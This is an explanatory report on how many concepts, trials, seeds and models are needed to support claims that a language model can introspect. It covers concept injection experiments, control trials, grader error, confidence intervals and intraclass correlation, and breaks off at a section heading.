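# How many concepts, seeds and models it takes to support a claim that a language model can introspect

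## What an introspection experiment measures and why its result varies

In research on large language models, introspection is a model's ability to report accurately on its own internal states. A model learns from vast amounts of human writing, much of it about thoughts and feelings and some of it about language models, so it can fluently describe its own workings even when the description has no connection with them. To tell a grounded report from an invented one, researchers set or measure an internal state, ask the model about it, and compare the answer with that state. An introspection claim is the claim that a model's report about its own internal state is accurate and that the state caused the report.

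Much of the later work copies or criticises an experiment from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) set four conditions for calling a model's report of its own internal state introspective. The report must be accurate. It must depend causally on the state, so that a different state would have produced a different report. The influence must run inside the network, not through text the model has already written. And the model must in some way represent that it is in the state before it reports it. Lindsey tested the causal condition by intervening on the state, and concedes that the evidence for the last condition is only indirect.

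### Activations and layers

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers). The vector passes through a stack of layers, each of which updates it using information from earlier tokens. These vectors are the model's activations, and the running vector that the layers update is called the residual stream. Training fixes the weights, which are the numbers that determine what each layer computes. The activations change with each new text, and they are the internal states discussed here.

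The models studied vary in size. *Detecting the Disturbance* (Hahami, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) used Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta that represents each token with 4,096 numbers at each of its 32 layers. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, 2026) used OLMo 3 32B, which has 5,120 numbers per token at each of its 64 layers.

After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final token into a score, or logit, for every possible next token. The software then picks the next token at random, favouring high scores. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0, the software always picks the top-scoring token. At 1, it uses the probabilities the model assigns, so the same question can receive different answers.

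### One concept injection experiment, step by step

In concept injection, researchers add a concept's vector to a model's activations and then ask the model whether it detects the concept. Lindsey first published the experiment on the web in 2025, with the full protocol in an appendix.

The first step is to compute a concept vector. Lindsey gave the model the prompt "Tell me about" followed by a word, and recorded the activations at one layer on the last token before the answer. The average of the same recording over 100 baseline words, such as "desks" and "laughter", captures what all prompts of this form share. Subtracting it leaves a direction in activation space that stands for the particular word:

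v(word) = h(word) − average of h(baseline words)

where h is the activation vector at the chosen layer. Lindsey did this for 50 randomly chosen words, among them "dust", "poetry", "secrecy" and "algorithms".

To inject the concept, software adds the vector to the residual stream at the same layer while the model runs:

h → h + α · v

The multiplier α is the injection strength, and Lindsey tried values of 1, 2, 4 and 8. He applied the injection at every token from just before the question through the model's answer.

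The text of the conversation was the same on every trial. A researcher tells the model that he can inject "thoughts" into its mind and that half the trials will contain an injection. He then asks whether the model detects an injected thought and, if so, what it is about. A concept vector is present on injection trials but not on control trials. Lindsey sampled 100 tokens of each answer at temperature 1.

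A second model, Claude Sonnet 4, graded the answers. To count as a success, an answer had to be coherent, claim that the model had detected something, and name the injected word or something close to it. The claim also had to come no later than the word. The order matters because a model that has already written "amphitheaters" for no reason can infer from its own text that something is odd. That would break the condition that the influence stay internal.

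Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of injection trials at the best injection strength and the best layer, which was about two thirds of the way up the model. Anthropic's production models made no false claims of detection in 100 control trials. An injection trial counted as a success only if the model both detected the concept and named it correctly, whereas any claim of detection in a control trial would have counted as a false positive. The hit rate, meaning the share of injection trials on which the model claims to detect anything, is therefore at least as high as the reported success rate. To check that injection did not simply make the model say yes, Lindsey also injected the same vectors before 20 unrelated questions whose correct answer is no, and found no increase in affirmative answers.

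Most trials failed. At low strength, the model usually denied any injection. Sometimes it mentioned the concept while denying the injection, as when an answer under the "ocean" vector added that the ocean was calm. At high strength, the concept dominated the answer or the text became garbled.

According to the appendix, Lindsey ran 50 trials for each combination of model, strength and layer, drawing the word for each trial at random from the list of 50. The number of trials per word in each combination was therefore not fixed and averaged one, and the 20% corresponds to about ten successful answers. If the draws were independent and words could repeat, which the appendix does not specify, about 18 of the 50 words would on average never have appeared in a given combination (a calculation made for this reference). This design can estimate an average over the list, but it provides almost no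 evidence about whether the ten successes came from ten unusually detectable words or from a modest chance of success shared by all fifty.

### Other designs

Concept injection requires access to a model's activations, but the experiment in *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) required only the ability to fine-tune a model, or train it further on new examples. Binder and colleagues asked models to predict properties of their own answers to hypothetical prompts, such as the second character or whether a number would be even. Fine-tuning on this task raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 32.6% to 49.4% on datasets it had not seen in training. That gain alone could come from learning general patterns in the model's behaviour, so they trained a second model on the first model's behaviour, with the same number and mix of examples, and compared how accurately each predicted the first. Llama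 70B predicted itself 17 percentage points more accurately than GPT-4o predicted it, which Binder and colleagues interpreted as privileged access. The advantage did not extend to tasks with long outputs, such as writing a story. The result is a gap between two models, so it depends on the choice of both.

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, tested whether models can report how they weigh the considerations in a decision. They invented 100 agents, such as a condo buyer, who chose between options that differed on five attributes, such as ceiling height. Each agent had random weights between −100 and +100 for the attributes. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices per agent, without including the weights in the data. They then estimated the learned weights from new choices and asked the models in separate conversations to report them. Reported and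 learned weights correlated at r = .54 for GPT-4o and .50 for GPT-4o-mini, compared with .10 and −.01 for the same models without fine-tuning. Training the models on correct reports raised the correlations to .74 and .75. Plunkett and colleagues caution that they did not test whether the models introspected. Training on the choices may have made the models disposed to state the matching weights without inspecting anything when they reported them.

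In a third design, the researcher perturbs one of several sentences and asks the model which one it was. Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026), in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, credit this localisation test to Godet (2025). It avoids a problem with yes-or-no questions. When Hahami and colleagues injected concepts into Llama 3.1 8B, the scores moved towards "yes" by 3.19 for the question about injection and by 3.22 for factual questions whose answer is no, so the shift was not evidence that the model detected the injection. A general lean towards "yes" does not help a model pick one sentence out of ten, and moving the injection through all ten positions averages out any preference for the first or last. On this test the same model reached 88% accuracy at its best setting, where guessing gives 10%. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, used ten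 token positions and added the answer "none", which allows control trials without an injection. These studies read the answer directly from the scores, so they don't need sampled text or a grading model.

Success at localisation may still be a modest achievement. Rubin and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple external classifier, to find the perturbed sentence from OLMo's activations as it answered. The probe was right 99.1% of the time in the finished base model. In the untrained network, with random weights, it was right 37.2% of the time, compared with 11.3% for shuffled labels. The location of a strong perturbation is therefore easy to read from the activations, and a model that reports it need not have wider access to its own computation.

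### What can vary

Suppose a second team repeats one of these experiments and obtains a different rate. The difference can come from at least five places.

Results vary by model. In the test by Zou and colleagues, which used concepts preselected as easy to localise, localisation accuracy averaged 54% for Qwen3-4B, 44% for Llama 3.1 8B and 66% for Gemma 3 12B. Lindsey found the highest success rates in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, but no strong relation between success and capability among the other Claude models.

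The result depends on which concept is injected. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran 100 injection trials for each of 500 concepts in Gemma 3 27B. The average detection rate was 38.2%, but 63 concepts were never detected and 55 were detected at least 90% of the time. A study that picked one of these concepts at random and ran 100 trials on it would have had a 13% chance of reporting complete failure and an 11% chance of reporting near-perfect success. The easiest concepts to detect also differ between models. Opus 4.1 did best on abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal", while the most detectable concepts in Gemma tended to be concrete and vivid, such as "garlic" and "thunderstorms".

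Two researchers can represent the same word by different vectors. Lindsey recorded activations at a single token, while Hahami and colleagues averaged them over all tokens of the prompt. For abstract concepts, Hahami and colleagues contrasted 20 sentences expressing the concept with 20 expressing its opposite or absence. Studies also measure a vector's strength in different units. An α of 4 means a vector four times as long as a typical activation in the work of Rubin and colleagues, but a vector of length 4 in that of Hahami and colleagues. Results for random vectors conflict. Opus 4.1 detected them on 9 of 100 trials, and only when they were large. Zou and colleagues found that localisation was below chance with random vectors. Yet OLMo scored 89.6% on a set of trials in which half the vectors were random, so it must have located at least 79% of the random ones correctly (calculated for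 this reference from the equal split).

Results vary with the prompt and the experiment's settings. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", without explaining injection, 2 of 50 answers suggested introspective awareness. In the localisation task, Llama 3.1 8B scored 72% when the positions were labelled with the digits 0 to 9 in order and 27% when they were labelled with number words in shuffled order. Its accuracy on control trials ranged from 13% to 97% across the same kinds of change. The injection layer matters as much. At the same strength, OLMo's accuracy was 37.7% for injection at layer 6 and 89.6% at layer 0.

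**The sampled answer.** At temperature 1, the same model, vector and prompt can yield a detection on one run and a denial on the next. Macar and colleagues attribute some of the variation in their per-concept rates to this sampling and some to inconsistency in the grading model. *Latent Introspection* (2026) found evidence of detection in the scores of a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, even though the model denied any injection in its sampled answers. The result also depends heavily on what the grader counts as a success. Lederman and Mahowald tested 821 concepts in a Qwen and a Llama model for *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), and report that the models often detected an injection but named the wrong concept. Such an answer passes if the rule requires only detection, but fails under Lindsey's rule.

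Researchers often report how many times they repeated an experiment as a number of seeds. A seed is a number that fixes a random process, so that the same seed reproduces the same outcome. Sampling answers uses a seed, and drawing the baseline words used to compute a vector, fine-tuning, and pretraining (the long first stage of training) can each have their own. "Ten seeds" can therefore mean ten sampled answers from one network or ten separately pretrained networks.

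### Standard error and confidence interval

Because of this variation, an observed rate is an estimate of the rate that endless repetition would give. The standard error measures how far such an estimate typically strays. Formally, it is the standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of the estimate over many repetitions of the study. For a proportion p observed in n independent trials,

standard error ≈ √( p(1 − p) / n )

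With p = 0.20 and n = 50 this comes to 0.057, or 5.7 percentage points. Quadrupling the number of trials halves it.

A 95% confidence interval is a range computed by a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated studies. The estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors is a good approximation when there are many trials and the rate is not close to 0% or 100%. It fails at the extremes. For example, if 100 control trials produce zero false positives, the formula gives a standard error of zero, which wrongly implies that the rate is known exactly.

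Papers differ in which of these quantities their error bars show, so readers need to check. Lindsey's bars extend one standard error either way, a range that under the same approximation captures the true value only about 68% of the time. Binder and colleagues draw 95% confidence intervals, which are nearly twice as wide for the same data. Plunkett and colleagues give 95% highest-density intervals, a Bayesian counterpart that contains the true value with 95% probability, given the data and the statistical model's assumptions. Rubin and colleagues' bars show one standard deviation across three data seeds, which describes the spread of the three results and is not a confidence interval for their average.

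Standard errors and intervals depend on what "repeating the study" means. If a repetition would use the same word and sample new answers, the standard error reflects only the randomness of sampling. One hundred trials on a single concept that the model can't detect would then give a precise estimate of zero, but no information about the other 499 concepts. An interval covers variation from a given source only if the study drew more than one case from that source and the calculation treats those cases as the sample. Fifty words drawn from a list can therefore support an interval for the whole list, but if all the answers come from one model, they contain no information about how much models differ.

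### Six kinds of claim

How much a study has to sample therefore depends on the claim it makes. Lindsey calls another result in the same study, that models can tell an injected concept from the text they are reading, an "existence proof" and does not claim that it is general. An existence claim needs a far smaller sample than a claim about concepts or models in general. A claim that a model lacks an ability requires testing more than one setting, because the model may fail at one and succeed at another. In Hahami and colleagues' localisation test, Llama 3.1 8B reached its 88% with injection at layer 2 but did no better than chance with injection at layers 11 to 20.

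| Claim | What the study has to sample | What it may hold fixed |
|---|---|---|
| The ability exists in this model | Repeated injection trials and control trials, at settings chosen on other trials | The model, the prompt and a small set of concepts |
| It occurs at this rate | Concepts drawn at random from a named list, with answers sampled at a stated temperature | The model, prompt, layer and strength, all of which belong to the description of the rate |
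| It holds for concepts in general | Many concepts of different kinds from a defined population, held out from the choice of settings, with more than one way of computing the vectors | The model |
| It survives retraining | Several models trained by the same recipe with different fine-tuning or pretraining seeds, according to which stage the claim concerns | The recipe, the concept list and the prompt |
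| It holds across models, or grows with size | Several models from several families; for growth, several sizes within a family, trained alike | The concept list and the procedure for choosing settings |
| It is absent | A wide range of prompts, layers, strengths and concepts, with enough trials to show that any effect is smaller than a margin set in advance, and a check that the method can find the ability where it exists | The model, if the claim concerns only that model |

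## Showing that a model detects anything at all

The least demanding introspection claim is that the ability exists in one model. In concept injection experiments, researchers must first show that the model reports detecting a concept more often when one is injected than when none is. A few dozen injection trials can show this if the model almost never reports a detection on control trials. Whether these reports reflect actual detection depends on what the controls rule out, not on the number of trials. Test results and intervals without a named source were calculated for this report and treat trials as independent, although repeated trials of one concept are not.

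### Ten successes against none

Lindsey recorded about 10 successes in 50 injection trials with Claude Opus 4.1, and no false positives in 100 control trials. If injection made no difference, the ten affirmative answers could have fallen on any of the 150 trials. The probability that all ten would fall among the 50 injection trials is

50/150 × 49/149 × 48/148 × … × 41/141 ≈ 0.00001

This calculation is Fisher's exact test. It gives a p-value, the probability of a split at least as uneven as the observed one if injection has no effect. The test works for very small counts because it counts arrangements directly rather than approximating.

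Choosing the best setting cannot explain a result this extreme. Lindsey reported the layer and strength with the highest success rate, and the best of many results tends to look better than it should, but the p-value stays below 0.001 even when multiplied by 100 to allow for a search over 100 settings.

Much weaker results would have been enough. With the same numbers of trials, three successes and no false claims give p = 0.036, and five successes and no false claims give p = 0.004. If the true success rate is 20% and the model never makes a false claim, a study of this size has a 99.9% chance of at least three successes.

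Whether a study can detect an effect depends heavily on the number of control trials. With 20 injection trials and 20 controls, a researcher needs at least five successes on the injection trials and none on the controls for a p-value below 0.05. A model with a true detection rate of 20% produces five or more successes in only 37% of such studies. With 100 controls and still no successes among them, two successes on the injection trials are enough, and the same model reaches two in 93% of studies. The extra controls add little work, because the same set can be used for every layer, strength and concept.

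### The size of the effect

The same ten successes leave the rate itself uncertain. The 95% Wilson interval, named after the statistician who published it in 1927, runs from 11% to 33%. For an observed rate p in n trials, with z = 1.96, its two ends are

( p + z²/2n ± z √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

The more familiar interval, p plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, gives 9% to 31% here. It relies on the central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent observations follow a bell curve. It also treats the observed rate as the true one when computing the standard error. When a model scores below its true rate by chance, the estimated standard error usually shrinks too, which makes the interval both too low and too narrow. The Wilson interval instead contains every possible true rate that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate, with the standard error calculated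 from that possible rate.

The normal-approximation interval and the Wilson interval differ more as the success rate approaches 0% or 100%. For one success in 50 trials, the normal-approximation interval runs from −2% to 6%, even though a rate can't be negative, while the Wilson interval runs from 0.4% to 10.5%. With 50 trials, the normal-approximation interval extends below zero for any count from one to three successes.

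Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated evaluations with known true rates and 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions to measure how often confidence intervals based on the central limit theorem contain the true rate. At 100 questions, the 95% interval contained it only 92.5% of the time, and less often with fewer questions. They advise against using these intervals for evaluations with fewer than a few hundred items. Wilson intervals and simple Bayesian ones contained the true rate about as often as they should at every size. The Python library SciPy can compute the Wilson interval in one line of code.

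A result can therefore establish whether injection has an effect but leave the size of the effect uncertain. If a second model had 5 successes in 50 trials, compared with 10 in 50 for Opus 4.1, the difference would not be statistically significant (Fisher's exact test, p = 0.26).

### What zero false positives shows

The usual tool for a count of zero is the exact interval, also called the Clopper-Pearson interval, which contains every rate under which the observed count would not be too surprising. Its upper limit then has a simple form:

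upper limit = 1 − 0.025^(1/n)

At this rate, all n trials would come out clean only 2.5% of the time. A researcher who only needs an upper limit on the rate can use a one-sided bound, which puts the whole 5% at the upper end and replaces 0.025 with 0.05. Bowyer and colleagues find that exact intervals are generally wider than necessary, but a cautious limit does little harm for a control count.

| Control trials, all clean | Upper end of the two-sided 95% interval | One-sided 95% bound |
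|---|---|---|
| 30 | 11.6% | 9.5% |
| 50 | 7.1% | 5.8% |
| 60 | 6.0% | 4.9% |
| 100 | 3.6% | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.2% | just under 1% |

To claim a false-positive rate under 1%, a researcher needs 299 control trials without a false positive. If there is one false positive, the researcher needs 473 trials. Even if the true rate is 0.5%, 299 trials have a 78% chance of producing at least one false positive.

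The number of control trials needed depends on the detection rate they are compared with. Lederman and Mahowald's *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* reports 30 control trials in Qwen3-235B and 50 in Llama 3.1 405B, with no false positives in either. Qwen's detection rate ranged from 53.9% with injection at layer 30 to 3.6% at layer 80. Thirty controls are ample to show that the layer 30 rate exceeds the false-positive rate, but too few to show this for layer 80. If the false-positive rate were also 3.6%, 30 controls would produce no false positives one time in three. The paper reports detection rates above zero at every layer, but a rate of 3.6% is evidence of detection only if it exceeds the false-positive rate, which could be as high as 11.6% given Qwen's 30 controls.

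These limits also apply only to the prompt used in the control trials. Those trials usually repeat a single text, so only the sampling of the answer differs, and at temperature 0 a hundred repeats give no more information than one. A different wording can have a very different false-positive rate. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", it answered yes 20% of the time with nothing injected and 42% of the time under injection. If both rates come from 50 trials, Fisher's exact test gives p = 0.03. A similar rise from zero, from 0 in 50 to 10 in 50, would give p = 0.001.

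The false-positive rate also depends on the model. Some variants of Claude that Anthropic had trained to avoid refusals often claimed an injection when there was none, and so did the base models, which had only been pretrained. None of the base models claimed to detect the right concept more often than it falsely claimed an injection. Each model and each wording therefore needs its own controls.

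### Mistakes by the grading model

A grading model makes mistakes of two kinds. Its sensitivity is the share of real detection claims that it recognises. Its specificity is the share of other answers that it correctly rejects. The rate it reports mixes the two:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

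true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, an observed rate of 20% gives a corrected rate of 0.15/0.85, or 17.6%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this correction for grading models, with sensitivity and specificity estimated from a calibration set, a sample of answers that people have also labelled.

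The grader's sensitivity and specificity are themselves estimates, and the interval should include their uncertainty. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged whether two review comments were similar. On 164 labelled pairs, it had a sensitivity of 61/70, or 0.871, and a specificity of 91/94, or 0.968. The researchers resampled the papers in their data 10,000 times, each time drawing new values for sensitivity and specificity and applying the correction, and used the middle 95% of the results as the interval. If a grader with these error rates marked 10 of 50 trials as successes, the corrected estimate would still be 20.0%, because the false positives and false negatives cancel, but the standard error would grow from 5.7 to about 7.0 percentage points.

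A poor grader makes the correction's denominator small, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the correction then becomes unstable. If sensitivity and specificity are both 0.60, the denominator is 0.20, and each percentage point in the observed rate moves the estimate by five points.

A count of zero false positives in control trials may mean only that the grader missed the model's detection claims. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of grading models that check automated transaction agents, concludes that an observed rate of 0% puts no bound on the true rate unless people have labelled some of the answers. The grader in that study recognised only about a fifth of the problem patterns. At that sensitivity, observing 0 false positives in 100 trials would be compatible with a true false-positive rate of 18%.

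Clean controls do give some evidence about how often the grader mistakes a denial for a detection. A grader with a specificity of 0.95 would flag 5 of 100 plain denials on average, and would flag none only 0.6% of the time. Lindsey's grader therefore probably had a higher specificity than that on control answers. Answers from injection trials are harder to grade, because a model may deny an injection and mention the concept in the next sentence, so the calibration set should come mainly from those trials.

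The grader's instructions also matter. Lederman and Mahowald told their grader, Claude 3 Haiku, to be very lenient about identification, so that "cold" would count as correct for "snow". They later found it sometimes too permissive, and for one experiment they searched the answers for the word itself. This leniency inflates the identification rate but doesn't change the detection rate. For detection, researchers should decide how to grade answers like "I'm not sure, maybe" before anyone sees the answers.

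### Answers left out of the count

Strong injections make some answers incoherent, and researchers score these answers differently. Lindsey counts them as failures. Lederman and Mahowald exclude them, along with off-topic and hallucinated answers, and compute detection rates from the rest. They keep answers in which the model denies having any mental states. Excluding those too would inflate the detection rates.

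Suppose 20 of 50 injection answers are garbled and 10 of the other 30 claim a detection. Lindsey's rule, which divides by all 50 answers, gives a rate of 20%. Excluding the garbled answers raises the rate to 33%, with a wider interval of 19% to 51% because fewer answers remain.

Both rates are valid, but they measure different things. The second covers only answers that stayed coherent after the injection, and those may come disproportionately from the concepts or settings that disturb the model least. Control trials rarely produce garbled text, so excluding garbled answers mostly affects the injection trials. The effect can be large. Lederman and Mahowald kept strengths for Llama at which at least 5% of answers were coherent at every layer. At that minimum, 821 trials leave about 41 coherent answers, and a detection rate of 30% among them would amount to 12 answers, or 1.5% of all trials.

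Papers can fix this by reporting the number of trials, excluded answers and detections. Readers can then compute both rates, as well as the lowest and highest possible rates. In the example, the detection rate is 20% if every garbled answer counts as a denial and 60% if every one counts as a detection.

### The bias towards "yes"

Even a real, well-measured difference between injection and control trials may have nothing to do with detection, because adding a vector can make the model more likely to answer "yes" to any question.

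In *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, Hahami and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B at 40 combinations of injection layer and strength. At every setting, the model's scores moved about as far towards "yes" on factual questions as on the question about injection. The two shifts correlated at r = 0.999, and the average difference between them was only −0.006 logits. The average difference matters because the shifts would correlate just as well if the score on the question about injection always moved twice as far. If an injection were strong enough to turn the answer into "yes", comparing a thousand injected trials with a thousand clean controls would give a tiny p-value for this model but no evidence of detection.

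An online post, *Introspection or confusion?*, describes the same pattern in Mistral Small, a 22-billion-parameter model, on the control question "Do you believe that 1+1=3?". The post attributes this to confusion. The model strongly favours "no" at first, and almost any disturbance pulls the scores for "yes" and "no" closer together.

The post also objects to counting answers, which is how Lindsey checked for this bias. The same shift in scores can change the answers to one question and not another. Suppose the shift is 3.2 logits, about the size in Llama 3.1 8B, and "yes" and "no" are the only possible answers. If "no" starts 3 logits ahead, the probability of "yes" rises from 5% to 55%. If "no" starts 10 logits ahead, as it might for an absurd statement, the probability of "yes" rises from 0.005% to 0.1%, and several hundred trials would probably not contain a single "yes". A researcher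 who counts answers would therefore see an effect on the detection question and none on the control.

The objection is weaker for larger models. Lindsey found that Opus 4.1 did not give more affirmative answers to unrelated questions, and its answers stayed coherent at strength 2, which he used for the main result. He also tested whether the vector makes the model more inclined to talk about the concept, so that it claims a detection in order to do so. When he changed the prompt to let the model talk about any concept if it detected nothing, Opus 4.1 still claimed detection in 18% of 50 trials. Hahami and colleagues accept that the bias did not appear in Claude and suggest that it may not arise in models with enough capacity. But Lindsey plots only the rates of affirmative answers, not the scores behind them, so the objection from equal shifts remains open for Claude.

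The explanation that injection pushes a model towards "yes" on every question is weaker for the two large open models, Qwen and Llama. Lederman and Mahowald asked each model 20 questions whose answer was obviously "no", while injecting the ten concepts that the model had detected most often, at 15 layers and five strengths. This gave 750 trials per question and 15,000 per model. For most questions, the model answered "yes" in fewer than 3% of trials. Among the questions that the model had answered correctly without injection, the exceptions were "Do you have a special interest in fruits?" for Qwen, at 22.7%, and "Do snakes have eyelids?" for Llama, at 11.2%. Lederman and Mahowald also measured the scores for "yes" and "no" at each layer by applying the model's final output step to the activations there. Injection moved these scores towards "no" on the factual questions but towards "yes" on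 the question about injection, even on trials where the model went on to deny an injection, so the shift was not the same for every question.

Results for mid-sized models are mixed. A commenter on *Introspection or confusion?* repeated the test with Gemma 2 models of 9 and 27 billion parameters. For some concepts, the answers to the injection question and the control question moved together. For others, such as "logic" in the larger model, only the answer to the injection question moved to "yes".

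The localisation tests avoid the problem, and they also need few trials. A model guessing with a 10% chance of success will get five or more right in 20 independent trials only 4.3% of the time.

### Questions with the same framing

Factual questions differ from the question about injection in their subject, but they also leave out the story about a researcher who can reach into the model's mind and does so on half the trials. An injected vector might produce "yes" only when the prompt includes that story. To test this, Lederman and Mahowald kept the story and changed its subject.

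With injection at layer 30 and strength 6, Qwen3-235B said it had hands and could feel them in 29% of coherent answers, after the researcher claimed to be able to switch that feeling on. Asked in the same way whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow's mind, it answered yes in 16.3%. Without injection it always said no. The relevant false-positive rate is the one measured under injection, which is above zero. Claims to detect an injected thought were still more frequent than these false positives at this layer, so some of the effect remains.

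A few dozen trials are enough only when the model almost never says yes in the strictest control. Suppose a model reports an injection in 10 of 50 trials and, under the same injection, says yes to an absurd control question in 8 of 50. Fisher's test gives p = 0.8. To have an 80% chance of telling a true rate of 20% from one of 16%, a researcher would need about 1,450 trials of each kind.

Another of these controls changed the interpretation of the whole study. With the vector injected into its own activations, Qwen read a transcript of the experiment and judged whether the other model in it had received an injection. Qwen had no evidence about the other model, so a "yes" could not come from detection. At many layers it answered yes about the other model as often as about itself, and Lederman and Mahowald conclude that its reports at those layers may not be genuine. At some early layers the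 rate for the other model was much lower, and an earlier version of their paper took this difference as evidence that the model has direct access to its own state.

They then noticed that the prompt about the other model was also much longer. When they asked about Qwen itself in an equally long prompt with a transcript, its detection rate at the early layers also fell. A short prompt about another model raised that model's rate well above its earlier level, though often still significantly below Qwen's own. They have withdrawn the earlier interpretation and now say only that they are less confident of direct access. The main experiment already had 61,575 injection trials in Qwen, so sampling error was not the problem, and even ten times as many trials would not have exposed the effect of prompt length as one more control prompt did.

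### Text that has the same effect as an injection

Even a model with no bias towards "yes" might be reacting to something other than the injection. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, point out that in Lindsey's design the model's current state is unusual on exactly the trials where someone has altered its activations. Accuracy on those trials cannot show whether the model is reporting the alteration or the unusual state.

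Singh and colleagues separated the two with a third kind of trial, the gaslight condition, which involves no injection. Instead, before the usual description of the experiment, the prompt has a long series of sentences telling the model, for example, that it is obsessed with a concept and that everything it says must relate to it. The researchers first searched for the layer and strength at which each model was most accurate. Then, for each of 32 concepts, they collected 500 answers in the gaslight condition and 250 under injection.

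In one version, the model could answer only that a thought had been injected or that nothing had happened. Gemma 3 27B never claimed an injection on control trials. It claimed one on 10.9% of injection trials and 48.5% of gaslight trials, so the text produced the claim more than four times as often as the vector did. Llama 3.1 8B claimed an injection on 19.6% of control trials, 35.8% of injection trials and 32.9% of gaslight trials. Qwen 2.5 72B almost never claimed one in any condition.

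The two-option version offers no accurate answer to a model that has just read a page of text emphasizing one word, and "injected" may be the closer of the two. Singh and colleagues therefore ran another version with a third option, that the researcher had manipulated the prompt. Llama 3.1 70B, which had done well with two options, performed near chance. Qwen3-32B mostly answered that nothing had happened.

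With a different wording of the three-option prompt, Llama 3.1 70B gave these answers:

| What the researcher did | "Nothing" | "Injected thought" | "Manipulated prompt" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66.1% | 11.7% | 22.3% |
| Injected a concept | 21.5% | 40.2% | 37.6% |
| Manipulated the prompt | 55.0% | 17.3% | 27.7% |

Singh and colleagues count this as a failure, because the model attributes injections to the prompt about as often as to an injection. Among answers that report any interference, the model chose "injected thought" 52% of the time after an injection and 38% of the time after a manipulated prompt. This 14-point difference is too small to call the reports specific to injections, but a model that detected only that something was unusual, and picked between the two labels at random, would show no difference on average.

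Another experiment by Lederman and Mahowald, however, shows that an oddity in the text is not always enough to make a model report a detection. They replaced the model's "Ok." near the start of the conversation with a single unexplained word, such as "Bread.", and injected nothing. Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B made no false claims of detection. The two results are compatible, because the models in this experiment were larger and one stray word is a much milder disturbance than a page of insistence.

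Singh and colleagues do not conclude that the models lack introspection. They expect that training could teach a model to tell the two interventions apart, but say that even this would not show that it represents its own states. A simple rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever an activation vector exceeds a certain length would pass the same test. A study can support the claim that a model detects an irregularity in its processing if it has ordinary clean controls, a check of the scores for bias, and matched questions under injection. To support the claim that the model recognises an injection, the study also has to include irregularities that came from the text.

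## How many concepts, and which ones

Clean controls can show that a model reacts to the vectors a study injected. Papers usually also describe what the model does with concepts in general, and support for that claim depends on how many concepts the researchers sampled. As before, numbers without a named source are this report's own calculations. They now treat concepts, not trials, as independent draws and assume that all trials of a concept are equally correlated.

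### Words as a sample

Psychologists debated the same problem fifty years ago. In *The Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy* (1973), Herbert Clark criticised experiments that compared how people process different kinds of words, such as words with one meaning and words with several. The researchers drew conclusions about kinds of words in general, but treated the words they used as a fixed set in their calculations. They therefore tested whether a difference would hold for new participants, but not for new words. A few unusually easy words could produce such a difference, and adding participants would only make it look more certain.

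In 2014, Jacob Westfall, David Kenny and Charles Judd showed that if a study has few stimuli, adding participants raises its power (the chance of finding a real effect) only up to a limit, which can be well below 100%. In concept injection the concepts are the stimuli, so adding trials on the same concepts has the same limit.

Clark's argument does not apply to claims about the listed words alone. An existence claim needs only one concept that the model reliably detects. If a company wants to know whether its model detects the twelve steering vectors used in deployment, those twelve are the whole population. In both cases, the only uncertainty comes from sampling the model's answers.

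The same data can therefore give two margins of error. Gemma 3 27B's average detection rate of 38.2% has a margin of about ±0.3 percentage points for the 500 words in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*. For words of that kind in general, the margin is ±2.5 to ±2.9 points, using the estimates of variation below.

### Intraclass correlation and effective sample size

Two trials with the same word tend to agree more than two trials with different words. The intraclass correlation, r, measures this as the share of the total variance that lies between concepts:

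r = variance of the true detection rates across concepts / ( p(1 − p) )

Here p is the average detection rate, and p(1 − p) is the total variance of a yes-or-no outcome. If every concept has the same detection rate, r is 0, and a second trial on the same concept adds as much information as a trial on a new one. If the model always detects some concepts and never detects the rest, r is 1, and a second trial on the same concept adds nothing.

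With m trials per concept, the variance of the average is larger than it would be for independent trials by a factor known as the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) r

The effective sample size is the number of trials divided by the design effect. With 50 concepts, 20 trials per concept and r = 0.5, the design effect is 10.5, so the 1,000 trials are equivalent to about 95 independent ones. If the model detected 20% of the injections, a Wilson interval would run from 17.6% to 22.6% based on 1,000 trials, but from 13.2% to 29.1% based on 95.

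Extracting a concept's vector again with a new seed, like repeating a trial, adds only limited independent evidence. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues used nine concepts and computed ten vectors for each, with different random seeds. Vectors for the same word should behave alike, so the correlation between their results, r, is probably high. If r is 0.8, the 90 combinations of concept and seed are worth about 11 independent observations.

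If some concepts have more trials than others, m in the formula becomes the sum of the squared trial counts divided by the total number of trials. This matters for Lindsey's 50 trials, because random draws may have given some words more trials than others. If words could repeat, m averages about 1.98, and at r = 0.35 the 50 trials are worth about 37 independent ones.

### Estimating r from 500 concepts

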